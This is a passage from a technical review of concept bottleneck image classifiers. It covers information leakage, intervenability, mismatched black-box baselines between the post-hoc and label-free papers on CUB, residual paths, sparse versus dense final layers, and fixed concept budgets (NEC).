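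The other cause is that an ordinary concept predictor treats concepts separately. Fur and scales never occur together, but a predictor that gives each a probability of one half implies a one-in-four chance that an animal has both. With soft scores, f can learn to discount such combinations, but with hard concepts it can't, because it learns only from true concepts, in which they never appear.

Havasi and colleagues therefore predicted concepts one after another, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones. For incomplete lists they added a side channel, a few unnamed yes-or-no units that f can use along with the concepts. These changes made hard models competitive with soft ones in task accuracy, and predicting concepts in sequence gave much better concept accuracy and better results after corrections. The side channel can also be switched off by averaging over the values its units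 are likely to take given the concepts. The same network therefore has one accuracy with the unnamed information and another without it, and only the latter is the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model in the strict sense.

Researchers disagree about how far hard concepts prevent leakage. Havasi and colleagues treat them as safe, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe much of the data. For this reason, *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the trainable f with a fixed table of which concepts count towards which class, and scores each class by summing its concepts' probabilities. Both views can be right, because a hard concept blocks the faint differences in the table above, but a long list of irrelevant concepts can still pass many bits to f.

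### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y when the true concepts c are already known:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

H is the uncertainty that remains about y. Estimating it involves training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their losses in predicting y. In the cats and dogs example, the loss is 0.693 with the true concepts alone and about 0.007 with the predicted concepts added. The leakage is therefore 0.686, nearly all the uncertainty about y that the true concepts left.

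The researchers tested the measure on synthetic data in which they set the amount of leakage. They used 30 levels of leakage, between 500 and 10,000 examples, and either 50 or 200 concepts, and averaged five runs for each setting. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the true leakage, but they depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative values, even though an amount of information cannot be negative.

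In a preliminary experiment, Makonnen and colleagues also trained joint models at a range of λ values, on 10,000 synthetic examples with 1,000 features each. Leakage fell as λ rose, regardless of the number of concepts. This supports the account of λ given above, and plotting the whole range is more informative than reporting one chosen value. But the curve shows leakage on synthetic data, so it can't be used to estimate how much a given λ changes accuracy on photographs.

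The measure also cannot detect leakage on the 112-concept version of CUB, the most popular benchmark. Every species there has its own concept profile, as Espinosa Zarlenga points out. The true concepts therefore determine the species, so H(y | c) and the measured leakage are both zero, however the model was trained. Yet joint training lowered the error by 4.4 points compared with sequential training. In both cases f learned from predicted scores, so the improvement must come from changes that joint training made to g. Koh and colleagues describe such changes as refining the model's version of the concepts, but this refinement is very close to leakage.

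Defining leakage one concept at a time can identify it even when the concept list is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it task leakage when a single concept's representation contains more information about the answer than that concept's true label does, and inter-concept leakage when it contains more information about another concept than the true label does. A yes-or-no label can supply at most one of the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species. If the score for "black wings" supplies more information about the species than its label does, the excess is leakage.

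### Whether leakage should count

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because a model confined to an incomplete concept list can be too inaccurate to use. He simulates such a list by keeping a random quarter of CUB's attribute groups, which leaves 22 concepts. An independent model reaches only 47.6% accuracy with this list, while a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units added to the 22 concepts reaches 73.3%.

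The hybrid also responds well to corrections, but only after a change in training. The loss gets another term, the task loss when all the concepts have their true values:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_{\text{int}} \, L_{\text{task, true concepts}}$$

This teaches f to use corrected concepts while the other units supply what the concept list leaves out. As the new weight, λ_int, grows very large, training approaches the independent scheme. On the 22-concept task, several leaky models, including the joint model that uses raw scores, benefited from corrections only when trained with the added term, often without reducing task or concept accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga chose λ_int by validation accuracy over the whole course of corrections, a more demanding rule than choosing by uncorrected accuracy.

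The study offers further evidence that the hybrid uses its concepts sensibly. For each species, the researcher compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid and in the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two independent models that differ only in random seed. Without the extra loss term, only 2.0 matched.

This is good evidence that leaky models can be correctable, and it refutes the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. It is weaker evidence about what the concepts contribute, because the comparison of weights covers only the five largest inputs, and 500 unnamed units can matter a great deal through many small weights. The hybrid also isn't a concept bottleneck model in the sense used here, since it doesn't compute its answer from the concepts alone. The 25.7-point gap between it and the independent model measures how much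 accuracy the missing concepts were worth, and doesn't show that a bottleneck loses less accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga would reply that a model without leakage explains no more than one with it. If the concept list lacks a concept that matters, the independently trained model can't give the full reason for an answer either, and it is wrong more often. This argument is persuasive for somebody choosing a system to use. On this view, a jointly trained model's accuracy fairly represents what the architecture can achieve, since the user gets the higher accuracy and can still read the concept scores.

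But papers also use the accuracy gap as evidence that the named concepts are enough for a task, and leakage makes that evidence misleading. The joint model with an AUC of 0.999 would suggest that two concepts are enough for a task that needs three. Havasi and colleagues add that a supervisor can't know whether a high concept score means that the concept is present or encodes something else. An independent model gives better evidence, preferably with hard concepts and a predictor that handles related concepts well. Its accuracy can still be low either because concepts are missing or because they are mispredicted, so it helps to also report the predictor's accuracy when it is given all the true concepts.

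### What a paper should print

Correcting concepts is the most practical check on a joint model because it needs no estimate of information. Laguna and colleagues turned it into a number, which they call intervenability:

$$\text{intervenability} = \text{average task loss before correction} - \text{average task loss after correction}$$

The value is positive when corrections help. For the dog in the table, setting fur to 1 raises the loss from 0.007 to about 5, so the value is close to −5. A model that starts with low accuracy has more room to improve, so papers should report accuracy before and after correction as well as the difference. The choice of models also affects the comparison. Laguna and colleagues compared their fine-tuned black boxes only with joint bottleneck models, although independent models had responded best to corrections on birds.

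Papers should report accuracy with no concepts corrected, with some corrected, and with all corrected, because the ranking of models can reverse as corrections are made. Espinosa Zarlenga found such a reversal on animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts. Joint models trained with the extra loss term were more accurate than independent ones before any corrections, but their accuracy fell as concepts were corrected. A user who planned to make corrections but saw only the uncorrected accuracies would have chosen the joint models.

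For a joint model, readers also need the value of λ, the rule used to select it, and whether the concept loss is a sum or an average. A curve of task accuracy and concept accuracy over the whole range of λ would be better, because it shows whether the chosen point is typical or the most favorable one. To interpret concept accuracy, readers need the score of a constant guess for comparison.

The independent and sequential results belong in the same table as the joint results. Adding them takes little extra training because both schemes use the same concept predictor, so a team that has trained a joint model needs to train the backbone only once more, then train two small answer predictors.

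## One bird classifier reported at 61% and at 77%

Post-hoc and label-free models both build on a pretrained network without changing its weights. If two teams test the same downloaded network on the same photographs in the same way, they should get the same black-box accuracy to the last decimal, because no new training introduces variation.

The post-hoc paper by Yuksekgonul and colleagues and the label-free paper by Oikarinen and colleagues appear to start from the same bird classifier. Both name a ResNet-18 trained on CUB and taken from a public collection called imgclsmob, and Oikarinen and colleagues say they used the same backbones as the post-hoc paper to make the comparison fair. But the post-hoc paper reports an accuracy of 61.2% for the black box and the label-free paper reports 76.7%, a difference of about 900 birds on CUB's test set.

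### Splitting the 15-point lead

A post-hoc model needs one vector for each concept. For "hooked beak", Yuksekgonul and colleagues take 50 photographs that show the concept and 50 that don't, run them through the frozen network, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of features. The concept vector is perpendicular to the boundary between them. A new photograph's score for "hooked beak" is how far its features extend along that vector. A sparse linear layer then predicts the species from the photograph's scores for all the concepts.

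Oikarinen and colleagues also put a linear concept layer on top of frozen features, but they train it to follow CLIP's scores for phrases generated by the language model GPT-3.

| Method | Black box | Bottleneck model | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 61.2% | 58.8% | 2.4 |
| Label-free | 76.7% | 74.3% | 2.4 |
| Difference | 15.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 |

Reading down the middle column, the label-free method looks 15.5 points better. But the black boxes differ by the same 15.5 points, and each method loses 2.4 points to its own black box. The formula for splitting a gap gives the same result. If A is the network as the post-hoc team ran it and B is the network as the label-free team ran it, then

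$$\underbrace{76.7 - 58.8}_{17.9} = \underbrace{(61.2 - 58.8)}_{2.4} + \underbrace{(76.7 - 61.2)}_{15.5}$$

So anyone who compares the post-hoc model with the label-free paper's black box will find a loss of 17.9 points, of which the bottleneck accounts for 2.4.

This undercuts one of the conclusions in the label-free paper. Oikarinen and colleagues note that their model, using a concept list from GPT-3, outperforms the post-hoc model on CUB even though the latter uses the expert list. The accuracies are correct, but their model was already ahead before either team added any concepts. The figures support the more modest claim that 211 concepts from GPT-3 reduce accuracy by about as much as the expert list does.

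Equal gaps don't show that the two methods are equally good, either. The post-hoc model makes 6% more mistakes than its black box, and the label-free model makes 10% more than its own. It is unclear whether the post-hoc method would still lose 2.4 points on a network that gets 76.7%. Better features might contain more information that the concepts fail to capture, or they might make the concepts easier to detect. Running the post-hoc method on the better-performing version of the network would test this directly, but neither paper does so.

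### What could have caused the difference

Neither paper explains the two baselines, so the cause is uncertain, though some explanations are more plausible than others.

The sampling error of an accuracy near 61% on this test set is about 0.6 points, too small to explain the gap between 61% and 77%. In the notes to their code, Yuksekgonul and colleagues point to the repository of the original concept bottleneck study for CUB's images and splits. Those splits set aside some training photographs for validation, but that can't explain the gap if both teams used the network as downloaded, because it had already finished training. A different set of test photographs could lower the accuracy, but they would have to be much harder to classify.

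The teams may have downloaded different checkpoints under one name. Ecosyste.ms, a registry of open-source software, lists 570 tagged versions of the collection. Its maintainer builds most models in one framework and then ports them to others. A faulty or early port could be less accurate, although 15 points would be a large drop.

Preprocessing seems the most likely cause. Before a photograph enters a network, the code resizes it, crops it and normalises the pixel values, usually by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The network's weights are suited to one particular version of these steps. According to the collection's page on the Python package index, PyPI's *Image classification and segmentation models for Gluon*, all its pretrained models need "the same ordinary normalization". The post-hoc team took its data from a project built around Inception-v3, which normally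 takes images 299 pixels wide, whereas ResNet-18 normally takes 224. If the team also reused that project's preprocessing, the ResNet-18 would have received photographs at the wrong scale or with the wrong range of pixel values. It would still recognise many birds, but fewer than with the correct preprocessing.

This explanation is inferred from the circumstances and has not been established as the cause. It could easily be checked by running the downloaded network on the same test photographs with each recipe and seeing whether the accuracy rises from 61% to 77%.

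If preprocessing caused the 15.5-point gap, the two teams used identical weights, and the gap isn't a backbone difference in the usual sense. The formula still counts it in the backbone bracket, because that bracket includes every difference between the two black boxes.

A replication wouldn't necessarily catch such a problem. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that the claim about preserving accuracy generally held up. The replication team built on the original code and filled in missing parts. If the code passes images to the network in the same way, it will produce the same baseline and the same gap. Such a replication can confirm the 2.4 points without testing whether 61.2% is the best the network can do.

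### Figures copied from an earlier version

The label-free paper marks its post-hoc accuracies with a star to show that they are quoted, not rerun. All of them match an earlier version of the post-hoc paper, so Oikarinen and colleagues copied them correctly, but at least two later changed in the final version.

| Dataset and concepts | Post-hoc, as quoted | Post-hoc, final version | Label-free | Lead as quoted | Lead over final version |
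|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, concepts from CLIP | 56.0% | 60.0% | 65.1% | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| CUB, labelled concepts | 59.6% | 58.8% | 74.3% | 14.7 | 15.5 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes, the revision cuts the label-free model's lead by almost half. It also narrows the post-hoc model's gap with its black box from 14.1 points to 10.1, compared with a gap of 5.0 for the label-free model.

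The remaining 5.1-point lead is better evidence than the lead on birds because both teams used the same CLIP image encoder, and the label-free paper quotes the post-hoc paper's black-box accuracy of 70.1%. Some of the lead comes from the concept list. The post-hoc team took its concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". When Oikarinen and colleagues drew their own list from ConceptNet, their accuracy fell to 63.6%, which would reduce the lead to 3.6 points. This comes closer to comparing the methods alone, although the lists still differed because the label-free method filters its concepts.

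On CUB, the revision instead increased the post-hoc gap from 1.6 to 2.4 points. The larger problem is that the label-free table combines figures from two sources in one column. The black-box figure of 76.7% has no star, so it is the label-free team's own, while the post-hoc figure of 59.6% below it is quoted. Subtracting one from the other gives a loss of 17.1 points, but the loss was 1.6 points in the version of the post-hoc paper that supplied the 59.6%.

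Quoting results from another paper saves work, and marking them with a star is honest. But a quoted bottleneck accuracy should appear next to the black-box accuracy from the same paper. If the table had shown 61.2% beside 59.6%, the mismatch would have been obvious.

### Four models on one frozen backbone

In an appendix, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare their method with a jointly trained bottleneck model. Both use the same frozen ResNet-18, the same concepts and a linear layer that predicts the species. The residual path in the third row is an extra route from the features to the prediction that bypasses the concepts.

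| Model | CUB accuracy | Gap with the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 61.2% | |
| Post-hoc | 58.8% | 2.4 |
| Post-hoc with a residual path | 61.0% | 0.2 |
| Joint bottleneck | 62.9% | −1.7 |

Any problem with the preprocessing presumably affects all four rows, so comparing the two bottleneck models here is much fairer than comparing models across papers. The joint model is 4.1 points more accurate than the post-hoc model. It also learned from roughly fifty times as many concept labels, with 112 for every training photograph, whereas the post-hoc model needs only about 100 photographs per concept. When the researchers reduced the number of labels for the joint model, it needed many more than the post-hoc model to reach the same accuracy. Joint training also lets the species labels shape the concept scores, which the post-hoc method does not, so some of the 4.1 points may come from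 leakage.

The joint model's negative gap is poor evidence that concepts improve accuracy, because the baseline is weak. The black box is the downloaded network with its original final layer and no further training. But this team fitted the joint model's layers to the features as its own code produced them, and searched over learning rates, concept weights and regularisation.

The missing baseline is a new linear probe trained on the same features. If the joint model's concept layer is linear, like the post-hoc model's, then it and the linear layer after it are equivalent to a single linear layer. At least one linear classifier on these features would then get 62.9%, and a well-trained probe could probably match it. Against a probe at 62.9%, the post-hoc model's gap would be 4.1 points instead of 2.4, and the joint model's advantage would disappear. A new probe might help even more if the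 preprocessing was wrong, because the original final layer was trained on different features.

### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

The joint model in the 2020 study, with its fine-tuned backbone, reached 80.1%, 17.2 points above this one. Fine-tuning adjusts the backbone's filters when the model gets a concept wrong, so the network can learn to detect a pale ring around the eye if a concept requires it. With a frozen backbone, the concept layer can only reweight existing features, so training the layers above the backbone cannot separate two birds that have the same features.

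Freezing the backbone explains only part of the 17.2-point difference, and perhaps a small part. The 2020 study also used a different architecture, and its standard black box was 21.3 points more accurate than this one. The label-free model is the best evidence that a frozen backbone can support a fairly accurate bird model. It got 74.3% with a frozen ResNet-18, only 5.8 points below the fine-tuned Inception-v3 and above the 72.6% that Saralajew and colleagues got from a joint model with ResNet-18.

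This backbone was trained to identify the same 200 species before being frozen, which helps accuracy. CLIP's encoder, which both teams used for CIFAR-100, had no such task-specific training. Papers call both kinds of backbone "frozen", whether their features are adapted to the task or general-purpose.

To measure the effect of freezing, a team would have to train the same joint model on the same ResNet-18 twice, once with the backbone frozen and once with it fine-tuned, and do the same for the black box. The accuracy gap between the joint model and the black box could well differ between the two settings, because fine-tuning lets the backbone adapt to the bottleneck. A frozen comparison measures how much accuracy a given network loses when someone adds concepts without retraining the backbone. This is the relevant figure for a team that can't retrain, but it doesn't show how accurate a concept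 bottleneck model could become.

### The residual path

The post-hoc model with a residual path, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call a hybrid, gets 61.0%, almost the same as the black box. They first train the post-hoc model without the residual path and freeze it. Then they train a second linear layer that maps the backbone's features directly to species, and add its output to the first model's. The second layer learns to correct the first model's errors.

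Let h(x) be the features of photograph x, C the matrix of concept vectors, W the weights from concepts to species, R the weights of the residual path and b a constant for each species. The species scores are

$$W C\,h(x) + R\,h(x) + b = (WC + R)\,h(x) + b$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier on the features. For any linear probe with weights V, setting R = V − WC makes the hybrid's predictions identical to the probe's, whatever C is, even if the concept vectors are random or all zero. The hybrid can therefore match the black box whether or not its concepts are useful, so its accuracy is no evidence that a pure bottleneck would also match. In practice, a penalty on large residual weights and a limit of ten passes through the data keep the match from being exact.

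In the earlier version, adding the residual path raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 43.2% to 68.4%, with 170 labelled concepts. The black box got 70.1%, so the hybrid lost 1.7 points and the model that uses only concepts lost 26.9. The paper's general claim that post-hoc models don't sacrifice accuracy depends on the hybrid. Oikarinen and colleagues left hybrids out of their table because they wanted to compare only fully interpretable models.

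Removing the residual path doesn't show whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that task accuracy can't show this either, because even random projections can achieve competitive accuracy.

There is still a reasonable case for the hybrid. The concept part is fixed before the residual path is trained, so a user can switch the residual off to see how well the concepts do alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest using the difference between the results with and without the residual to measure how incomplete the concept list is. On the two CIFAR datasets, they also found that the residual path mostly changed answers the concept model was unsure about, and that the changes corrected mistakes.

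The researchers also tested whether a user can still control the model through its concepts. They used photographs in which a class appeared with a misleading object in training but not in testing, such as tables that always appeared with dogs. They removed the dog concept's influence on "table" and rescaled the remaining weights. Averaged over ten such cases, this raised accuracy by about 9 points for the pure model and 6 for the hybrid. The hybrid probably gained less because its residual path still carried information about dogs. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, and the gains were nearly equal, at 9.9 points for the pure model and 9.4 for the hybrid. However, the 2024 replication could not sufficiently reproduce the claim that users can edit post-hoc models in this way.

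## Dense and sparse baselines in the label-free study

The label-free bird model reached 74.3% accuracy using only about 30 of its 211 concepts for each species, while its black-box baseline reached 76.7% using all 512 of its features for every species. The 2.4-point gap therefore combines the effects of two changes, from features to concepts and from a dense final layer to a sparse one. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained a sparse black box and a dense bottleneck model, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The same bottleneck model is several points worse or several points better than a black box, depending on which black box it is compared with.

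### How the label-free model works

In the first of the method's four steps, the researchers ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then remove phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases too close to a class name, and concepts that CLIP barely detects in the training images. Without the class-name filter, a model might explain its prediction of "cat" by citing the concept "a cat".

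Second, they run every training image through the frozen backbone and, separately, use CLIP to score it for each concept. Third, they train a linear layer on the backbone's features, with one unit per concept, to imitate those scores. For one concept, let q be the unit's outputs over all training images and p be CLIP's scores, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q^3 \cdot p^3}{\lVert q^3 \rVert \, \lVert p^3 \rVert}$$

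where each entry is cubed separately. An image three standard deviations above the average enters as 27 and an image one standard deviation above it enters as 1, so the match depends mostly on images that show the concept strongly. The researchers drop any concept whose similarity on validation images stays below 0.45.

Fourth, they freeze the concept layer and train a linear final layer from concepts to classes, adding an elastic-net penalty on its weights w to the usual task loss:

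$$L_{\text{task}} + \gamma \left( 0.99 \sum |w| + 0.01 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \sum w^2 \right)$$

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the concept weight λ. The first sum grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless raising it would reduce the task loss faster than the penalty grows. The second sum penalises large weights disproportionately, which favours sharing weight between similar concepts. One weight of 0.5 and two weights of 0.25 add the same amount to the first sum, but the pair adds half as much to the second.

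The elastic net is a classic statistical method. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, wrote a program that can fit it at the scale of deep learning and applied it to ordinary networks without concepts. The program starts with γ high enough to make every weight zero, then lowers it in steps, producing a series of layers from empty to dense. Oikarinen and colleagues chose layers with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Their ImageNet model keeps 34,550 of about 4.5 million weights.

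### Three gaps on five datasets

Besides CUB, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the study uses CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Places365 (scenes in 365 categories). On each dataset, both models use the same frozen backbone. All accuracies are percentages.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense black box | 88.80 | 70.10 | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
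| Sparse black box | 82.96 | 58.34 | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
| Dense bottleneck | 87.50 | 67.93 | 74.25 | 48.25 | 74.09 |
| Sparse bottleneck | 86.40 | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |

These accuracies give three gaps for each dataset, in percentage points.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse bottleneck against dense black box | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
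| Sparse bottleneck against sparse black box | −3.4 | −6.8 | 1.7 | −5.2 | 2.4 |
| Dense bottleneck against dense black box | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

On CIFAR-100, the sparse bottleneck model is 5.0 points less accurate than the dense black box and 6.8 points more accurate than the sparse black box. Averaged over the five datasets, it is 3.8 points less accurate than the dense black box and 2.3 points more accurate than the sparse one.

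Oikarinen and colleagues quoted the two dense CIFAR baselines from the post-hoc paper. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reproduced both to within 0.3 points. They trained their own linear probes on CLIP's ResNet-50 and got 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on CIFAR-100.

### Why the sign changes

Making the final layer sparse also reduces the black box's accuracy, and on three of the datasets its drop is much larger than the bottleneck model's.

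| Dataset | Training of the backbone | Features | Concepts | Points lost by black box | Points lost by bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP, on images with text | 1,024 | 128 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP, on images with text | 1,024 | 824 | 11.8 | 2.8 |
| CUB | CUB | 512 | 211 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 2,202 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 4,505 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

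The sparse gap equals the dense gap plus the accuracy the bottleneck loses from sparsity, minus the accuracy the black box loses from sparsity. On CIFAR-100, this gives 2.2 + 2.8 − 11.8 = −6.8.

The black box loses little accuracy with a sparse final layer on CUB and ImageNet, where the backbone was trained on the same classes it was tested on. That training gave photographs of the same class similar features, so a few features are probably enough to recognise each class. CLIP was not trained for a particular set of classes, and the Places365 backbone learned to recognise objects instead of scenes. Information about a class is then likely to be spread over many features, and a layer restricted to about 30 of them would miss most of it.

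The bottleneck model loses less accuracy because only its final layer is sparse. Each concept score is a weighted sum of all 1,024 features from the CLIP backbone, so 30 concepts can draw on all of them, while the sparse black box can use only 30 features. The concepts also come from a list that GPT-3 wrote for these particular classes.

The kind of inputs to the final layer matters more than their number. On CIFAR-10, the bottleneck's final layer has an eighth as many inputs as the black box's, yet the bottleneck is more accurate when both layers are sparse. On ImageNet, the bottleneck is less accurate in the same comparison despite having more than twice as many inputs. More inputs can still help a sparse layer if they include more concepts suited to each class, but that effect can't be isolated here because the five datasets also differ in backbone and number of classes.

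*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the role of the backbone. It compares the same kinds of model with about 30 weights per class, using two backbones on the same five datasets. In all ten combinations, the label-free model's accuracy falls between those of the dense and sparse standard models. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the label-free model gets 66.0%, which is 7.1 points below the dense standard model (73.1%) and 9.0 points above the sparse one (57.0%).

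Sparsity lowers that standard model's ImageNet accuracy by 16.1 points, compared with 1.8 in the label-free study. This is probably because Du and colleagues used CLIP's ResNet-50 instead of one trained on ImageNet's classes. They call it only "ResNet50", but its dense accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are within about half a point of those that Zhao and colleagues got with CLIP's version. Du and colleagues' description of the standard model is also ambiguous, because they define it as a projection from the concept layer. It was probably fitted to the backbone's features, as its sparse accuracies on the two CIFAR datasets are within a point of the sparse black box's in the label-free study.

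### The case for each baseline

Oikarinen and colleagues concluded from the sparse comparison that their bottleneck "does not reduce accuracy". The argument for the sparse baseline is that both final layers have the same sparsity limit, so any remaining difference must come from their inputs. This is the relevant comparison for a team that has already decided that every class must depend on about 30 inputs. But even against this baseline, the bottleneck model is less accurate on CUB and ImageNet, so the conclusion is too general.

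The accuracy gap between the sparse models also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the concepts, because the bottleneck model has an extra dense layer between the features and the sparse layer. A stricter control would give the black box a dense layer of the same size without concepts.

A sparse black box is a real option for some users, because sparsity can make even unnamed features more useful to a person. Wong and colleagues built sparse models for debugging, and on ImageNet they reduced the features per class from 2,048 to about 20 while accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%. They showed people five features that a model used for a hidden class, then asked which of three images the model would rate highest for that class. People were right 63% of the time for the sparse model and 36% for the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

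Most users, though, choose a black box for its accuracy and have no reason to make it sparse. For them, the dense black box is what they would otherwise deploy, and the first row of gaps, from 2.4 to 5.0 points, is the price of the interpretable model. Moving first to a dense bottleneck and then to a sparse one splits that price into two parts:

| Part of the gap | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
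|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding concepts | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Making the final layer sparse | 1.1 | 2.8 | −0.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Total | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

If concepts are added before sparsity, they account for the whole loss on CUB, while sparsity accounts for nearly all of the loss on Places365. The split changes if the order is reversed. Making the Places365 black box sparse first loses 10.1 points, and adding concepts then recovers 5.2. The total loss is still 4.9 points, but concepts now appear to help. Both orders are valid, because the value of a concept layer depends on how many inputs the final layer may use.

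The dense comparison tests the concept layer with no limit on the final layer, and the gaps are small, from 0.3 to 2.5 points. One reason is that two linear layers in a row can act as one, so a dense bottleneck can often recover much of an ordinary linear classifier. The dense model is also hard to interpret. For one photograph of a poodle, its decision was spread over more than 4,500 concepts, and the ten largest contributions explained almost none of it.

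It is less certain how much users notice this. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations listing the five most influential concepts and asked which were more reasonable. Workers preferred the sparse label-free model to either standard model in about 65% of ratings, but sparsity itself made little difference. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect the test was unsuited to detecting its benefit. The top five concepts are often similar in both versions, but they explain only a few percent of a dense model's decision and often 60–70% of a sparse one's. The workers saw only the concepts' names, so they couldn't tell how much of the decision was left unexplained.

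### Fixing the number of concepts

If sparsity changes the gap this much, comparing one method at 30 weights per class with another at 200 is hardly fair. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proposed that researchers first bring every method to the same number of effective concepts, or NEC. For a final layer with C classes and k concepts,

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{w_{ij} \neq 0\}$$

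where w_ij is the weight from concept j to class i, and the term in the sum is 1 if that weight is nonzero and 0 otherwise. A bird model with 1,000 nonzero weights and 200 species has an NEC of 5. This is an average, so some species may use more than five concepts. With a dense layer, the NEC is simply the total number of concepts.

The researchers argue that a low NEC limits leakage, keeps explanations short enough to read, and allows comparisons between methods with different concept lists and final layers. They recommend reporting accuracy at an NEC of 5, which is low enough for a person to check every concept, and the average accuracy at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. To reach a target NEC, they train several versions of the final layer with different penalties, take the one with the closest NEC, and remove its smallest weights until it matches the target.

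They also tested whether one could leave a model as it is and show users only its five largest weights per class. On CUB, removing the other weights changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions, so those five concepts often don't account for its answer. The same step changed only 0.12% of their own model's predictions, but they had already trained that model at an NEC of 5, so this result was nearly guaranteed.

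That model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. The study compares it with the label-free method and with a concept layer of random, untrained weights. These are the accuracies at an NEC of 5:

| Dataset and backbone | Random layer | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
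| CIFAR-100, CLIP ResNet-50 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

Srivastava and colleagues report 76.7% accuracy for the dense black box with a ResNet-18 on CUB. Cutting the label-free model's budget from about 30 concepts per species to 5 lowers its accuracy from 74.3% to 53.5%, which widens its gap with the black box from 2.4 points to 23.2. VLG-CBM's gap on the same backbone is only 0.9 points.

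The random layer tests whether the budget has removed leakage. On CUB, its accuracy falls to 25.4% with CLIP's features, which supports the proposal that a small budget limits leakage. With the ResNet-18, it still reaches 68.9%, 15.4 points more than the label-free model, although its units represent no concepts. A small budget evidently can't prevent meaningless units from passing on class information when the backbone's features already separate the species.

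VLG-CBM's own result on that backbone has a related weakness. Its accuracy is 75.79% at an NEC of 5 and averages 75.82% over all six budgets, so extra concepts barely improve it. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, attribute this to the labelling. For each training photograph, the detector searches only for concepts listed for the correct species. If a concept is on just one species' list, only photographs of that species can be labelled positive for it, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species.

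When they had the detector search for every concept in every photograph, accuracy with a budget of five fell to 69.1%. The small 0.9-point gap is therefore weak evidence that five visual concepts are enough to identify a bird. (They counted concepts slightly differently, so the fall from 75.8% is not exactly like for like.)

The tables that compare methods at fixed budgets also contain no sparse black box. They rank bottleneck methods but, unlike the label-free study, don't show the accuracy gap between a bottleneck model and a sparse black box. Srivastava and colleagues reported no error bars because repeating the experiments would have been expensive. The missing error bars hardly matter for a lead of 20 points, but on ImageNet with CLIP their average lead over the label-free model is less than half a point.

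### How later papers use the measure

Researchers have adopted the idea of a budget but have not agreed on its size or on what it should count. Du and colleagues hold the NEC near 30 and report 56.9% on CUB for the label-free model, probably with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone. Srivastava and colleagues report 31.4% for it at an NEC of 5. Comparing the two figures directly would be badly misleading, even though both papers control the NEC. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports accuracy at several budgets and includes a linear probe as an upper bound. On ImageNet with ten concepts, its model gets 34.6%, more than twice the baseline's accuracy, and the lead is smaller at larger budgets.

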